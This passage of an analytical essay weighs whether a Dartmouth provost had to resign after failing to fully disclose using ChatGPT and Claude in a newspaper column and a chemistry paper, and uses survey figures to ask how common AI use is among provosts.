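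The case for resignation is stronger if it rests on the provost's duties rather than the offence itself. Suppose a Dartmouth professor had failed to disclose using AI in a paper in November, and a dean had asked the provost for advice. Schnell would have had to judge a colleague for something the committee had just found he had done himself. If he was strict, the professor could have called him a hypocrite, and if he was lenient, he would have seemed to be excusing himself. The committee also reported that he had not cooperated sufficiently with an inquiry the president had ordered, which would make it much harder for the president to keep him than the mistake alone.

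In Schnell's favor, the committee identified only two missing disclosures. A journal can often fix such an omission with a correction, and a newspaper can add a note or refuse the writer's next column. Schnell had also told Semafor about ChatGPT before Dartmouth began any inquiry. If he had then admitted that he had broken the Post's rule and declared all his AI use to the journal, resignation would seem harsh.

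The timing of the chemistry paper makes this defence harder to accept. In the three weeks between Semafor's story and the paper's publication, Schnell knew that journalists were interested in his AI use, and he could have asked the journal to add a statement. He may not have connected a newspaper column with a paper already on its way to publication. But when he did write to the journal, he left out Claude. By then, his account of his AI use was at least as serious a problem as the use itself.

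The middle position is that he should have disclosed his use of AI and answered questions about it candidly. This applies better to the journal than to the Post, because the Post barred AI altogether. It also supports a more limited outcome than his complete departure from the university, since doubts about a leader's candour are a good reason for him to stop leading but do not obviously rule out a return to teaching and research. By Beilock's account, leaving was his own decision, so it is not good evidence that Dartmouth thought him unfit to be a professor.

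### How common is AI use among provosts?

Defenders of Schnell can point out that provosts at other institutions use AI too. In the Inside Higher Ed survey that Palmer cited, released on 22 September, 71% of chief academic officers said they used AI in their work, and 65% said they used it to draft messages. The 71% includes those who used it for drafting, so about nine in ten of the provosts who used AI used it for that purpose.

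The precision of these figures depends on how many provosts answered. Even with only 100 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points in either direction, and both figures would still be majorities. A biased sample would be a bigger problem. Provosts who like AI may have been keener to answer a survey that asked about it, while others may have been reluctant to admit using it. These errors would bias the figures in opposite directions.

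The survey does support Hendershott's view that it is not unusual for a provost to write with AI. Schnell says he wrote the column first and then had ChatGPT refine it. Many other provosts apparently use AI to help write the draft itself, at least for campus messages.

However, the quoted figures do not cover columns or scientific papers, or whether provosts disclosed their use of AI. A message about next term's timetable has no outside publisher with a disclosure rule, and its readers may already assume that an assistant wrote some of it, so a provost could be among the 65% without breaking any rule. Another could secretly use AI only for a journal article and be counted in the survey as an ordinary user. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how many provosts have done what Schnell did. Even if many have, that would show only that he was unlucky to be caught, and would not make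 the practice honest.

### The newspaper and the journal

The two publications whose rules he broke have said much less than Dartmouth. There is no public sign that the Post responded to the committee's finding. It could have attached a note to the column, as the Financial Times did with a guest column in August.

ChemSystemsChem received Schnell's email on 6 October, but Dartmouth's report mentions no reply from the journal. The paper's readers would need a published correction to learn about the AI. An accurate correction would have to mention Claude, so the journal could not simply print his email.
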